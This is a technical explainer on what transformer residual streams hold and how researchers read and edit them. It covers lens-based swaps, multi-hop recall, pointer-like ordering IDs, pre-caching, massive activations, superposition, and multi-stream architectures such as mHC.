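If the vector contains 3 units of "France" and the strength s is 2, the edit removes those 3 units and adds 6 units of "Japan". With directions from the J-lens, the swap made the model give the new country's capital in 73% of pairs at layer 20. On a similar task about products and the companies that make them, it worked in 45% at layer 21. Directions from the logit lens worked in 2% and 16% at the same layers, respectively, and random edits of the same size worked in at most 1%. Copying the whole vector worked in 99% and 95% of cases, so the vector usually contained what the model needed, even when the swap failed.

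The swap worked at most 7% of the time for antonyms and for translating words into French, although copying the whole vector worked 80% to 88% of the time. In the early layers, the J-lens ranked these words low at their own tokens. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that a word with many senses has no consistent effect for the J-lens to average until context settles its meaning, at around layer 16. The lens didn't rank "comfortable" in its top five until layer 23, after the handoff. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that a vector doesn't hold a piece of information.

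At the last token, by contrast, the logit lens direction worked better. Adding a word's logit lens direction made the model output that word at least 90% of the time from layers 6 to 8 onwards, depending on the task. The J-lens direction didn't achieve this until layers 22 to 30. The logit lens direction raises the word's score at the output, and residual connections carry that direction to the final layer almost unchanged. The J-lens direction represents what later layers usually turn into the word, so it works better at a token that the model still has to reason from.

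### Readable at two tokens, used at one

Zahedi and colleagues then tested questions with an unstated middle step, such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. It answered 25 of 46 questions about US cities correctly, and 30 of 51 about cities elsewhere, where the middle step is a country. In most of its mistakes, it gave the middle step as the answer, such as "Florida" for Tampa. The experiments used only the questions it answered correctly.

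A state such as "Texas" was readable at two tokens, the city's and the last. At the city's token, the J-lens had the state among its top five words from a median of layer 7, and the logit lens only from layer 22. At the last token, the J-lens showed the state from a median of layer 23 and the capital from layer 27. A control state, taken from another question, never entered the top five at the city's token and entered it in at most 16% of cases at the last token.

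They then swapped the state or country for another one and counted how often the model gave the matching new capital:

| Edit | US cities | Other cities |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the state or country at the city's token, J-lens directions | 92% | 98% |
| The same swap, logit lens directions | 38% | 25% |
| Swap the city itself at its token | 65% | 85% |
| Random edit | 0% | 0% |
| Swap the state or country at the last token | at most 8% | at most 22% |

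The J-lens swap at the city's token worked about as often as copying the whole vector from a question about another city. The US figure comes from 40 pairs at layer 21 and has a 95% confidence interval of 82% to 100%, while the interval for the other cities, at layer 18, is 92% to 100%. Swapping the state worked better than swapping the city, which is good evidence that the model looks up the capital from the state.

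The swap from "Texas" to "California" at the last token made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento". So that copy of the state can affect the output, but the model doesn't seem to compute the capital from it.

Copying whole vectors supports this, with some reservations. Up to layer 24, copying a vector changed the answer only at the city's token, and from layer 25 only at the last token. At layers 23 and 24, "Texas" is usually already readable at the last token, yet replacing the whole vector there had no effect. However, later layers could have fetched the state again from the city's token. From layer 25, the copied vector may already contain the new capital, so its effect doesn't show whether the model uses the state at the last token.

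For cities outside the US, the lens readings wrongly made it look as if the model had memorised a shortcut straight from city to capital. In 77% of those questions, the capital became readable at the last token no later than the country did. But changing the country at the city's token redirected the answer 98% of the time, which wouldn't happen if the model bypassed the country.

These results come from one model, narrow prompts and single-token words. The handoff came at layers 21 to 22 for direct questions and at layers 24 to 25 for questions with a middle step, so the layer also depends on the task.

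### Following a pointer

A model can also leave information where it is and store a reference to it elsewhere. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studied this with simple stories, such as one in which Bob fills one container with beer and Carla then fills another with coffee. The model has to say what Carla believes her container holds. The paper analysed three models, and the layer numbers below are for Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

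The model marks each character, container and drink as first or second in the story, using what Prakash and colleagues call ordering IDs. The vector at "coffee" receives the IDs of Carla and her container, which serve as an address, along with the ID "second drink". When the question mentions Carla and the container, copies of their IDs go to the last token as a pointer. Attention turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key, and their dot product is high because both come from the same IDs. The last token therefore attends to "coffee" and retrieves the ID "second drink". It then uses this ID as a new pointer to retrieve the word itself.

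| Layers | Token | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Characters and containers | Their own ordering IDs |
| 33–38 | Drinks | IDs of the matching character and container, and of the drink |
| 34–52 | Last token | ID of the right drink |
| From 56 | Last token | The drink itself |

The clearest evidence comes from a second story, in which Carla comes first and has tea. Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's vector from this story into the original one. When they copied it above layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 test cases, so the vector held the drink itself. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but the wrong answer for both stories. At those layers, then, the vector held a reference to whichever drink came first.

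At layer 40, the information needed for the answer is split between two tokens. The last token holds the ID "second drink", and only the drink's own token links that ID to "coffee".

Patching one token at a time can miss such an arrangement. Other stories include a sentence about whether one character can see what the other does. Patching the vectors of that sentence changed the answer only at layers 10 to 23, and patching those of the question and answer changed it only after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither patch worked alone, because each changed one end of the reference and left the other matching the old story. Patching both ends together changed the answer at these layers too.

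### Why a vector holds what only later tokens need

In all of these examples, a token's vector contains information that the model uses only at a later token. Zahedi and colleagues give another example, in which the prompt asks for the capital of the country where the Sydney Opera House stands and then tells the model to think step by step. At the question mark, the J-lens ranks "Canberra" first from layer 25 onward, although the next word is "Think".

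The researchers looked for such early answers in 258 questions that the model answered correctly with written reasoning. Before the first word of reasoning, the J-lens already ranked the correct answer first somewhere in the grid for 92% of questions about a single fact, 43% of those that combined two facts, and 63% of those that needed several steps in a row. It ranked a plausible wrong answer first in at most 5% of these questions. The exception was puzzles about putting objects in order, where the right answer ranked first in 5% of cases and a wrong one in 16% to 20%. The researchers didn't edit these early answers, so the answers may play no part in the reasoning that follows.

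Prakash and colleagues suggest that storing information early is useful because the later text that determines what is needed isn't yet available to the model. This explains the benefit but not how training produces it, since the loss at each token depends only on the prediction made there. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) considers two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one token because it will help at later ones, even if it's irrelevant to predicting the next token. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the information that helps predict the next token also happens to be useful later.

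The two differ in the gradients they need. Write $\theta_i$ for the weights as the model uses them at token i, and $\ell_j$ for the loss on the prediction made at token j. The total gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal L=\sum_i\Big(\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i+\sum_{j>i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j\Big)$$

The inner sum is the part of the gradient that flows from later predictions back to earlier tokens, which it can do only through attention. Only this part trains the model to compute information at one token for use at later tokens. Wu and colleagues removed it by blocking the gradient from each prediction to the vectors at earlier tokens, which they called myopic training. The model can still attend to earlier tokens and learn to use whatever their vectors happen to contain.

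In the "dogs often" model, the gradient from the score for "bark" reaches the embedding of "dogs" only through attention, so myopic training would remove it. The embedding might still learn to mark the plural as a breadcrumb, because the word right after "dogs" is more likely to be "are" than "is".

Wu and colleagues first tested a task that needs pre-caching. At each position n, the model sees a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and it must output

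$$y_n=z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i})+(1-z_n)\,x_n$$

The sine of the current number is never needed for the current output, but it may be needed for the next ten. A two-layer transformer does best by computing each sine as soon as it gets the number, and adding up the stored sines when the switch is on. In a model with ordinary training, linear probes found the sine of the current number after the first layer, even at p = 0.01, when there is a 90% chance that no later output needs it. At that value of p, the loss divided by p was 0.096 with ordinary training. With myopic training it was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 that a model would get by always answering zero. The myopic model had the same architecture but failed to store the sines because it was trained without the gradients from later outputs.

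Ordinary text gave a different result. GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that couldn't attend to earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, so myopic training kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing the earlier text. At this size, most of what later tokens use seems to be breadcrumbs. The gap between ordinary and myopic training was larger in bigger models, up to Pythia's 2.8 billion parameters, so pre-caching may matter more there. However, the Pythia models started from checkpoints that had already undergone ordinary training, so the larger gap could partly reflect how hard it is to adapt a big model that already relies on pre-caching.

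Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third explanation, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every token, so if a feature helps to predict the next word at some tokens, the weights will also compute it at tokens where it doesn't help. Myopic training doesn't remove this effect, so the small gap in GPT-2 doesn't show that everything in a vector is useful for that token's own prediction.

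Rofin and colleagues measured how much each part of the gradient contributed to the features of a transformer trained on Othello moves. The transformer's vectors represent the state of the board, including squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. For those squares, the 95% confidence interval for the contribution was 2.9 to 9.9 for circuit sharing and 0.6 to 3.1 for pre-caching, while the interval for the gradient from the next move included zero. Circuit sharing therefore probably did more than pre-caching to create this apparently useless information. But circuit sharing can't always replace pre-caching. The researchers' myopic models failed to learn a task in which one attention layer must mark the tokens that follow an "A" so that the next layer can find them.

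Storing information for later tokens could also make the current prediction worse. Wu and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by training a GPT-2 model only to predict the next word, while a separate, ordinary model supplied the vectors for earlier tokens. Its loss was 3.26, which was 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, used separate vectors for storing information and making predictions in models with 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters. This lowered the loss by 0.04 to 0.07, but a control with the same extra computation and no separation achieved more than half of the improvement at most sizes. Separation accounted for about 0.02 at every size. The two experiments used different data, so the agreement may be a coincidence, but both suggest that the conflict is real and fairly small.

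The two jobs don't compete equally at every layer, because no later token reads the output of the top layer. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) trained probes to recover the previous token from each layer of a standard transformer. The probe's loss rose from 2.16 at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12, the last layer. The previous token therefore stays recoverable from the stream through most of the model, but much of that information is lost in the last two layers, where later tokens have little or no chance to use it.

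## Directions and subspaces within the vector

There is one residual vector for each layer and token, and in a large model it contains thousands of numbers. In the "dogs often" model, the first number is positive for a plural subject and negative for a singular one. A real model need not have a similar entry, because a transformer's architecture gives no entry a meaning of its own. The same model can be written in infinitely many coordinate systems, and which numbers represent whether the subject is plural depends on the system.

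### Rotating the stream

Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, which only rotates or reflects vectors. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that a model's output stays exactly the same if we:

- replace each embedding e by Qe
- replace each matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ that reads from the stream by $W_{\text{in}}Q^{\top}$
- replace each matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ that writes to it by $QW_{\text{out}}$
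- replace the unembedding $W_U$ by $W_UQ^{\top}$.

The proof follows the vectors up through the layers. Qx is as long as x, so dividing by the length gives N(Qx) = QN(x). With σ for whatever a sublayer does between its two matrices, the next vector is

$$Qx+QW_{\text{out}}\,\sigma\big(W_{\text{in}}Q^{\top}QN(x)\big)=Q\big(x+W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}N(x))\big)$$

The rotation cancels before σ, so each sublayer computes what it did before, and the result is the original vector, rotated. The unembedding then undoes the rotation.

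For example, we can rotate the first two slots of the toy model by 45 degrees, which leaves lengths and angles unchanged. After attention, the vector at "often" is now (−0.14, 1.27, 0) instead of (0.8, 1, 0). The neuron that added up the first two slots now has input weights (0, 1.41, 0), so it reads only the second slot and gets the same total of 1.8. "Bark" still scores 2. The plural, which had a slot to itself, is now spread across two.

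Whether this works exactly depends on the normalisation:

| Normalisation of a sublayer's input | Can we rotate the stream? |
|---|---|
| RMSNorm with no learned factors, or one shared factor | Yes |
| RMSNorm with a learned factor for each entry | Yes, after moving the factors into the next matrices |
| LayerNorm | Yes, after also moving the subtraction of the mean into earlier matrices |
| A separate function of each entry, such as DynamicTanh | No |

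*QuaRot* (2024) describes moving the factors. LayerNorm needs the extra step because subtracting the mean singles out the all-ones direction, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Moving the factors doesn't work for models such as Gemma 3 that also normalise each sublayer's output, because no matrix lies between those factors and the stream.

Ashkboos and colleagues used this freedom to shrink models. They rotated the stream so that its entries lined up with its principal components, then deleted the entries with the least variance. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on a set of tasks.

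### Why some coordinates stand out

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found that the entries of a residual vector aren't normally distributed. In a typical layer of a model with 200 million parameters, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached unusually large values. If the coordinates were arbitrary, a typical direction would contribute about 1/√d of its length to each entry, or 1/64 for d = 4,096, and the entries would be roughly normally distributed. After a random rotation, the values did look normally distributed.

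The most extreme cases are massive activations, usually defined as entries with a magnitude above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median entry of the same vector. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found them in 20 of 24 recent models. The largest value in Gemma 3 27B was about 696,000, in a vector with a median of 31, while the largest in Qwen3.5-27B was 167. An explanation must cover both why the vectors become so large and why the large values line up with coordinates.

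The optimiser is the best explanation for the alignment. Plain gradient descent takes the same step however the coordinates are rotated, but Adam divides each weight's update by the size of that weight's past gradients. If the first gradient is (3, 4), Adam moves both weights by the same amount, along (1, 1). In rotated coordinates where the same gradient is (5, 0), it moves along (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original coordinates. According to *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), rotation also leaves the steps of Muon and Shampoo unchanged, while it changes those of RMSProp and Lion, as it does Adam's.

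Elhage and colleagues arrived at Adam by elimination. Large entries still appeared when they replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike. Models they trained with fixed random rotations between the sublayers and the stream learned just as well, which is evidence against the alignment helping with rounding errors. They didn't try another optimiser, but Caples and Neuhaus did in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model twice on children's stories. Its excess kurtosis passed 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with gradient descent, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

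That model was very small, but other results support the same conclusion. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) kept Adam but computed its gradient statistics in rotated coordinates, which practically eliminated the outliers. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) prevented outliers by combining Muon with changes to the normalisation and embeddings.

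Even a favoured coordinate has no fixed meaning. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three versions of Pythia-410m with different random seeds. The three largest coordinates at the token with the massive activations were different in every version.

### Why the values get so large

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced massive activations through several Llama and Qwen models. One or two early sublayers write the extreme values, later ones barely change them, and a few near the top cancel them by writing the opposite values. In Llama 2 7B, the fourth of 64 sublayers writes them and the 62nd cancels them, which makes them an unusually clear case of content that persists in the stream.

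The early MLP adds approximately $\lambda_k(s\cdot h)^2$ to each affected coordinate k, where h is the MLP's normalised input. All these coordinates share nearly the same direction s, so they become large together, in almost fixed ratios. This happens mostly at the first token of a text. That token can attend only to itself, so attention always applies the same linear map to it, which turns its vector towards s. In the models tested, more than 98% of vocabulary items produced massive activations when placed first.

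Normalisation then gives later sublayers almost the same input for each of these tokens. Suppose a vector of 4,096 numbers has one entry of 1,000 and the rest are 1 or −1. RMSNorm turns the large entry into about 64 and the others into about 0.06, so what is specific to the token nearly vanishes. Its keys lie in a subspace of only one or two dimensions. This makes the token a convenient attention sink. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so the head can put its attention on the sink when no other token is useful.

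But attention sinks don't require massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different kinds of normalisation:

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each sublayer's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are. The last two designs kept them, with much smaller activations and no loss in perplexity.

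Another proposed benefit of large values is that they reduce gradients during training. An attention sink receives gradients from many later tokens, and normalising a longer vector shrinks them. McClendon and colleagues tested this in a model with 51 million parameters by removing large coordinates one at a time. The gradient changed in inverse proportion to the vector's length, whichever coordinate they removed. Removing the largest coordinate changed the length by only about 5%. If large values do help training this way, the benefit depends on the vector's length rather than on any particular coordinate.

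Vemula (2026) argues in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* that models need these outliers. He gave small models a separate, protected stream for the final prediction, and a smaller outlier appeared there too, concentrated on the first token. But the protected stream gets its content from the ordinary one, and the outlier was in the same coordinate in both, so it may have been copied. In the same experiments, normalising queries and keys reduced the outliers and left perplexity about the same. A trained model may depend on its outliers, but training can evidently produce models that predict about as well without such large ones.

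### More features than dimensions

If information belongs to directions, a vector can represent more features than it has entries. The usual hypothesis is that a residual vector is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions, $x\approx\sum_i a_iv_i$, where $a_i$ is the strength of feature i and $v_i$ is a direction of length one. A sublayer can read feature j with a dot product:

$$v_j\cdot x=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

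The sum on the right is interference from other features. It is zero if all the directions are perpendicular to each other, but a d-dimensional space has at most d such directions. In superposition, the model uses more than d directions, so some interference remains.

Allowing a little overlap makes room for many more directions. The cosine between two random directions exceeds ε in size with a probability of at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. Among N random directions there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so if N is no more than $e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$, we expect fewer than one pair to overlap by more than ε. Some set of N directions must therefore have no such pair. For d = 4,096, this gives:

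| Largest cosine allowed | Smallest angle | Directions certain to fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 4,096 |
| 0.1 | 84.3° | 28,000 |
| 0.15 | 81.4° | 10 billion |
| 0.2 | 78.5° | 6 × 10¹⁷ |

Reading the features is harder than fitting them in. Take 28,000 random directions, and suppose that k features are active with a strength of 1. The reading for an inactive feature should be 0, but interference gives it a standard deviation of √k/64. If a neuron treats any reading above 0.5 as a sign that the feature is present, it will sometimes be wrong:

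| Active features | Typical interference | Inactive features that read above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.08 | Almost certainly none |
| 100 | 0.16 | About 19 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | About 4,200 |

Superposition works well only if few features are active at once. Training could find better directions than random ones, for instance by making features that often occur together nearly perpendicular. The calculation shows how much room the vector has for features, but not how much of that room a trained model uses.

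### Small channels between attention heads

Some information travels between layers in a very small part of the stream. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied this in GPT-2 small, whose residual vectors have 768 entries. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". Earlier research found that a "mover" head in layer 9 copies a name from the text, and "inhibition" heads in layers 7 and 8 steer the mover head away from the repeated name.

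To find the channel between them, Merullo and colleagues split each inhibition head's combined value and output matrix into simpler pieces with a singular value decomposition:

$$W=\sum_{i=1}^{64}s_i\,u_iv_i^{\top}$$

Each piece reads the stream along one direction, $v_i$, and writes along another, $u_i$. The next measurement was how strongly each piece feeds into the matrix that the mover head uses to choose where to attend. This measure was mostly noise for whole heads but much clearer for single pieces. One piece of a layer-8 head scored five standard deviations above that head's average.

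Deleting the highest-scoring piece of a head usually weakened the mover head's preference for the right name by 7% to 14%. Merullo and colleagues also replaced an inhibition head's whole output with a multiple of the direction written by a single piece. Changing the multiple shifted the mover head's attention between the first name and the second, regardless of what the names were. The direction therefore represents a position in the text, much like the ordering IDs that Prakash and colleagues found in Llama.

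Copying only these one-dimensional signals from one prompt to another reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one by 97.5%, but switched its answer in only 35% of cases. The signals clearly matter, but they aren't the only thing that determines the answer.

One direction is enough to distinguish two names, but longer lists require more. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a list of objects, then a shuffled copy with one missing, and had it name the missing object. Changing a single inhibition signal could move the mover head's attention only to the first or last object. They then varied three signals together, from −100 to 100 in steps of 10, and recorded which object got the most attention at each point. The resulting three-dimensional space split into regions, one for each position in the list. With around nine or ten objects, the regions became small and began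 to break up.

This could help explain why the model does worse on longer lists. Setting the three signals to the region for the right answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy rose to about 51%, roughly what the unedited model achieved with four objects. The researchers had to supply the position of the right answer, so the result shows that the subspace controls which object the model retrieves, not that the model could have found the answer unaided. It also suggests that the limit comes from the few directions these heads use, since 765 other dimensions were available.

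Merullo and colleagues found a similar channel in Pythia-160m. They didn't find one between two other kinds of head, which communicate through attention keys, so small channels may not be universal. Larger models also get worse as lists get longer, though more gradually, and it isn't known whether they use the same mechanism.

### Features that need several dimensions

Some information, such as a position in a list or a day of the week, may not fit along a single direction. To work out what day comes three days after Saturday, a model could place the seven days around a circle, about 51 degrees apart, and turn by three steps. A single direction can't represent the circle because it gives only the cosine of the angle, which is the same for two points that mirror each other across the axis.

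In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found circular features like this in language models. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, grouped the learned directions into clusters, and looked at the shape each cluster traced out. They then moved the hidden state around a circle while a model did modular addition, in which sums wrap around as days of the week do. The answers changed as predicted, so the model was using the circle to do the addition.

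The evidence on how models represent truth is harder to interpret. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) had models answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." They searched for sets of up to five perpendicular directions that would change the answer when added or removed, with little effect on unrelated text. They then removed random positive combinations of these directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed nearly every true answer to a false one, whether the set had one direction or five. In Gemma 2 2B, the success rate fell from 100% with two directions to 27% with five.

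Yu and colleagues conclude that at least some models represent truth in five or more dimensions. But adding several different directions could change the answer even if only one direction, w, mattered. Five perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of 0.45 with w, so adding any of them would also push the vector along w. The removal results are stronger evidence, because if only w mattered, removing one of the five would take away only a fifth of the component along w. A simpler alternative is that some of the directions may change which word the model outputs rather than whether it represents the statement as true, since the researchers chose them for their effect on "Yes" and "No".

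### Additive but not linear

Lenses and steering both treat the residual vector as something one can add to or project with predictable results. People often justify this by saying that the residual stream is linear. John Hewitt disputes that justification in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*:

1. A residual vector is the sum of the outputs of all the sublayers below it, so it is linear in those outputs.
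2. Steering requires something else. If we add v at one layer, we want to know how the vectors at later layers will change.
3. Every later sublayer now gets a different input, and its output changes in a nonlinear way because of the normalisation and the MLP's activation function. Attention also brings in information from other tokens.
4. The later vector is therefore not the old one plus v, or plus any simple function of v.
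5. So the fact that the stream is a sum gives no guarantee that lenses or steering will work.

In the toy model, subtracting 0.8 from the first slot at "often" after attention lowers the score for "bark" by 2. Subtracting 1.6 lowers it by 2.4, not 4, because the neuron has already switched off.

Hewitt also rejects the argument that sublayers at least read from the stream linearly. An MLP starts by multiplying its input by a matrix, but that doesn't make the whole MLP linear. The MLP ignores any direction that the matrix maps to zero, but there may be no such direction. The architecture does guarantee that the logits are a linear function of the final normalised vector. This supports using the unembedding to read the last layer, but not the middle layers.

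The objection seems right, but it is consistent with lenses and steering working. Hewitt accepts that adding vectors often has useful effects, and suggests that residual connections may make it easier for training to find functions that behave this way. He argues that researchers should judge each method by its results, for example by whether steering works better than prompting.

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from intervening on the model. Merullo and colleagues used the weights to find a likely channel, then tested it by changing the model's activations. Zahedi and colleagues judged their swaps in Gemma 3 4B by whether the model's answers changed as intended. Neither result depends on assuming that the stream is linear.

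The logit lens fails on BLOOM and OPT, although both have additive residual streams, so this architecture alone is not enough to make a lens valid.

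## Models with several residual streams, or without a single one

A standard transformer adds every sublayer's output to the residual stream with a weight of 1. Several recent architectures change this rule so that sublayers can draw more on some earlier outputs than on others. This tests whether models use the stream to store information. If models predict better when their sublayers have more choice about what to retrieve, they were probably using what earlier layers had written. But the same changes also alter the gradients, which could explain the improvement instead.

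The Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI compares these designs in *Attention Residuals* (2026) by writing the input to sublayer l as a weighted sum:

$$u_l=\sum_{i=0}^{l-1}M_{l,i}\,v_i$$

Here $v_0$ is the token's embedding, $v_i$ is the output of sublayer i, and $M_{l,i}$ is the weight that sublayer l gives to that output. In a standard transformer, every weight is 1. The team sees two problems with this: the growing stream dilutes earlier outputs, and gradients are uneven, with the largest in the earliest layers.

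### Parallel streams

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Hyper-Connections*, gave each token several residual vectors instead of one. They wanted to escape a trade-off in earlier designs between vanishing gradients and "representation collapse", in which the vectors at neighbouring layers become too similar. If the n vectors of a token are the rows of a matrix X, a sublayer F updates them by

$$X_{l+1}=B_lX_l+C_l\,F_l(A_lX_l)$$

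The n read weights in $A_l$ combine the streams into one vector of the usual size, which the sublayer processes as before. The n write weights in $C_l$ set how much of the output goes to each stream, and the n × n matrix $B_l$ mixes the streams with each other. The model recomputes all these weights for each token. With n = 4, a common choice, this adds very little arithmetic.

Suppose a model has two streams and no mixing between them. Sublayer 3 writes with weights (1, 0) and sublayer 4 with weights (0, 1). If sublayer 9 reads with weights (1, 0), it receives sublayer 3's output but not sublayer 4's. In an ordinary transformer, sublayer 9 could ignore sublayer 4's output only if that output lay along directions that sublayer 9's weight matrices don't respond to.

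The weak point is the mixing, because content that passes through many layers is multiplied by one mixing matrix after another. A gain of only 14% per sublayer compounds to a factor of about 2,600 over 60 sublayers. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a 27-billion-parameter model at DeepSeek in which the gain over several layers peaked at about 3,000. The loss also jumped unexpectedly after about 12,000 steps.

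Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), makes each mixing matrix doubly stochastic, meaning no entry is negative and every row and column sums to 1. To get such a matrix, the model exponentiates the raw entries and then rescales columns and rows in turn, 20 times. The product of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so the gain can't build up. The largest gain they measured fell to about 1.6 rather than exactly 1 because 20 rounds of rescaling only approximate a doubly stochastic matrix.

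Constrained mixing can't make the streams explode, but it can erase the differences between them. Suppose two streams have the values 10 and 2, and at each step each stream keeps 90% of its own value and takes 10% of the other's. After one step, the values are 9.2 and 2.8. Their sum is still 12, but their difference has fallen from 8 to 6.4, and after 20 steps it is below 0.1. Streams can hold different information for long only if the mixing matrices stay close to the identity. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* found that mixing often does stay near the identity after the first layers.

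Both versions improved on the standard design in Xie and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter models:

| Test | Standard | Hyper-connections | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 73.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
| Average of all eight tests | 53.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 |

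The final training loss with mHC was 0.021 lower than with the standard design, and training took 6.7% longer. DeepSeek then used mHC in two much larger models, with 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Each has four streams, according to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures. DeepSeek changed the attention mechanism and the optimiser at the same time, so we can't tell from these models' scores how much mHC contributed.

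### Which part of mHC helps

Xie and colleagues concluded that mixing, the exchange of information between streams, was critical and accounted for most of the benefit. In a test with unconstrained hyper-connections, learned mixing alone lowered the loss by 0.022. Adding learned read weights increased the reduction to 0.025, and adding learned write weights as well increased it to 0.027.

A later study found that mHC works about as well without it. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, trained models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for any token:

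| Design | Loss | Average score on five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard residual stream | 1.678 | 52.4 |
| mHC | 1.659 | 55.0 |
| mHC without mixing | 1.660 | 55.4 |
| mHC with unconstrained mixing | 1.657 | 56.2 |

The two results are compatible. Zhang and colleagues found that unconstrained mixing with fixed read and write weights does about as well as mHC, and so do learned read and write weights with no mixing. Either change alone gives most of the gain. Xie and colleagues added mixing first, so they measured only the further gain from adding the read and write weights. Their test also used unconstrained mixing, whereas the mixing in mHC itself seems to do very little.

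Without mixing, it's easy to see what the streams do. Each output stays where a sublayer put it, and the weight that sublayer l gives to the output of an earlier sublayer i is

$$M_{l,i}=A_l\,C_i$$

The dot product of a later sublayer's read weights and an earlier one's write weights determines how strongly the later sublayer reads the earlier one's output. This resembles the product of a query and a key in attention, but across layers instead of tokens. With four streams, each "key" has only four numbers, so a sublayer can favour some groups of outputs over others but can't single out one output among dozens.

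### Whether parallel streams hold different information

Having several streams doesn't guarantee that a model puts different things in them. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained an mHC model with four streams and 781 million parameters to find out. At one layer at a time, they set two streams to zero and measured how far the model's predictions moved, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They then restored one of the two streams and calculated how much of the damage this undid. The mixing matrices stayed fixed at their normal values throughout. These are the averages over all layers:

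| Streams removed | Recovery from restoring the first | Recovery from restoring the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84% | 59% |
| 0 and 2 | 81% | 75% |
| 0 and 3 | 71% | 66% |
| 1 and 2 | 58% | 81% |
| 1 and 3 | 67% | 82% |
| 2 and 3 | 73% | 72% |

Peng and colleagues describe streams 0 and 2 as redundant because either one can largely make up for the loss of both. Stream 1 was the least useful in every pair. They found no case in which the two streams were enough together but neither was enough alone.

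The evidence for redundancy is weaker than these percentages suggest. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. Suppose two streams hold entirely different information, but losing either shifts the logits by the same amount in the same direction. Losing both then doubles the shift and quadruples the divergence, so restoring either stream recovers 75%. The figures for streams 0 and 2 are close to that. Setting a stream to zero also produces a state that never occurs in ordinary use.

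Two other measurements do suggest that the streams have somewhat different functions. In the middle layers, the streams formed two groups with similar contents. When Peng and colleagues patched in a stream from a prompt with one word changed, streams 0 and 2 affected the prediction more than streams 1 and 3, and the effect of stream 2 lasted well into the middle layers. They couldn't trace particular facts, because the model correctly answered only 65 of nearly 22,000 factual prompts.

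*Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* reports that both the signal and the interpretable features are concentrated in one dominant stream. The streams are interchangeable at the start, so which one becomes dominant is arbitrary. An extra stream may therefore go largely unused unless training encourages its use. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) trained different streams of a retrieval model for different objectives. Streams with different objectives became increasingly dissimilar in the final layers, while those with the same objective stayed very similar. The benefit remained when the mixing matrices were fixed at the identity, so it came from the read and write weights.

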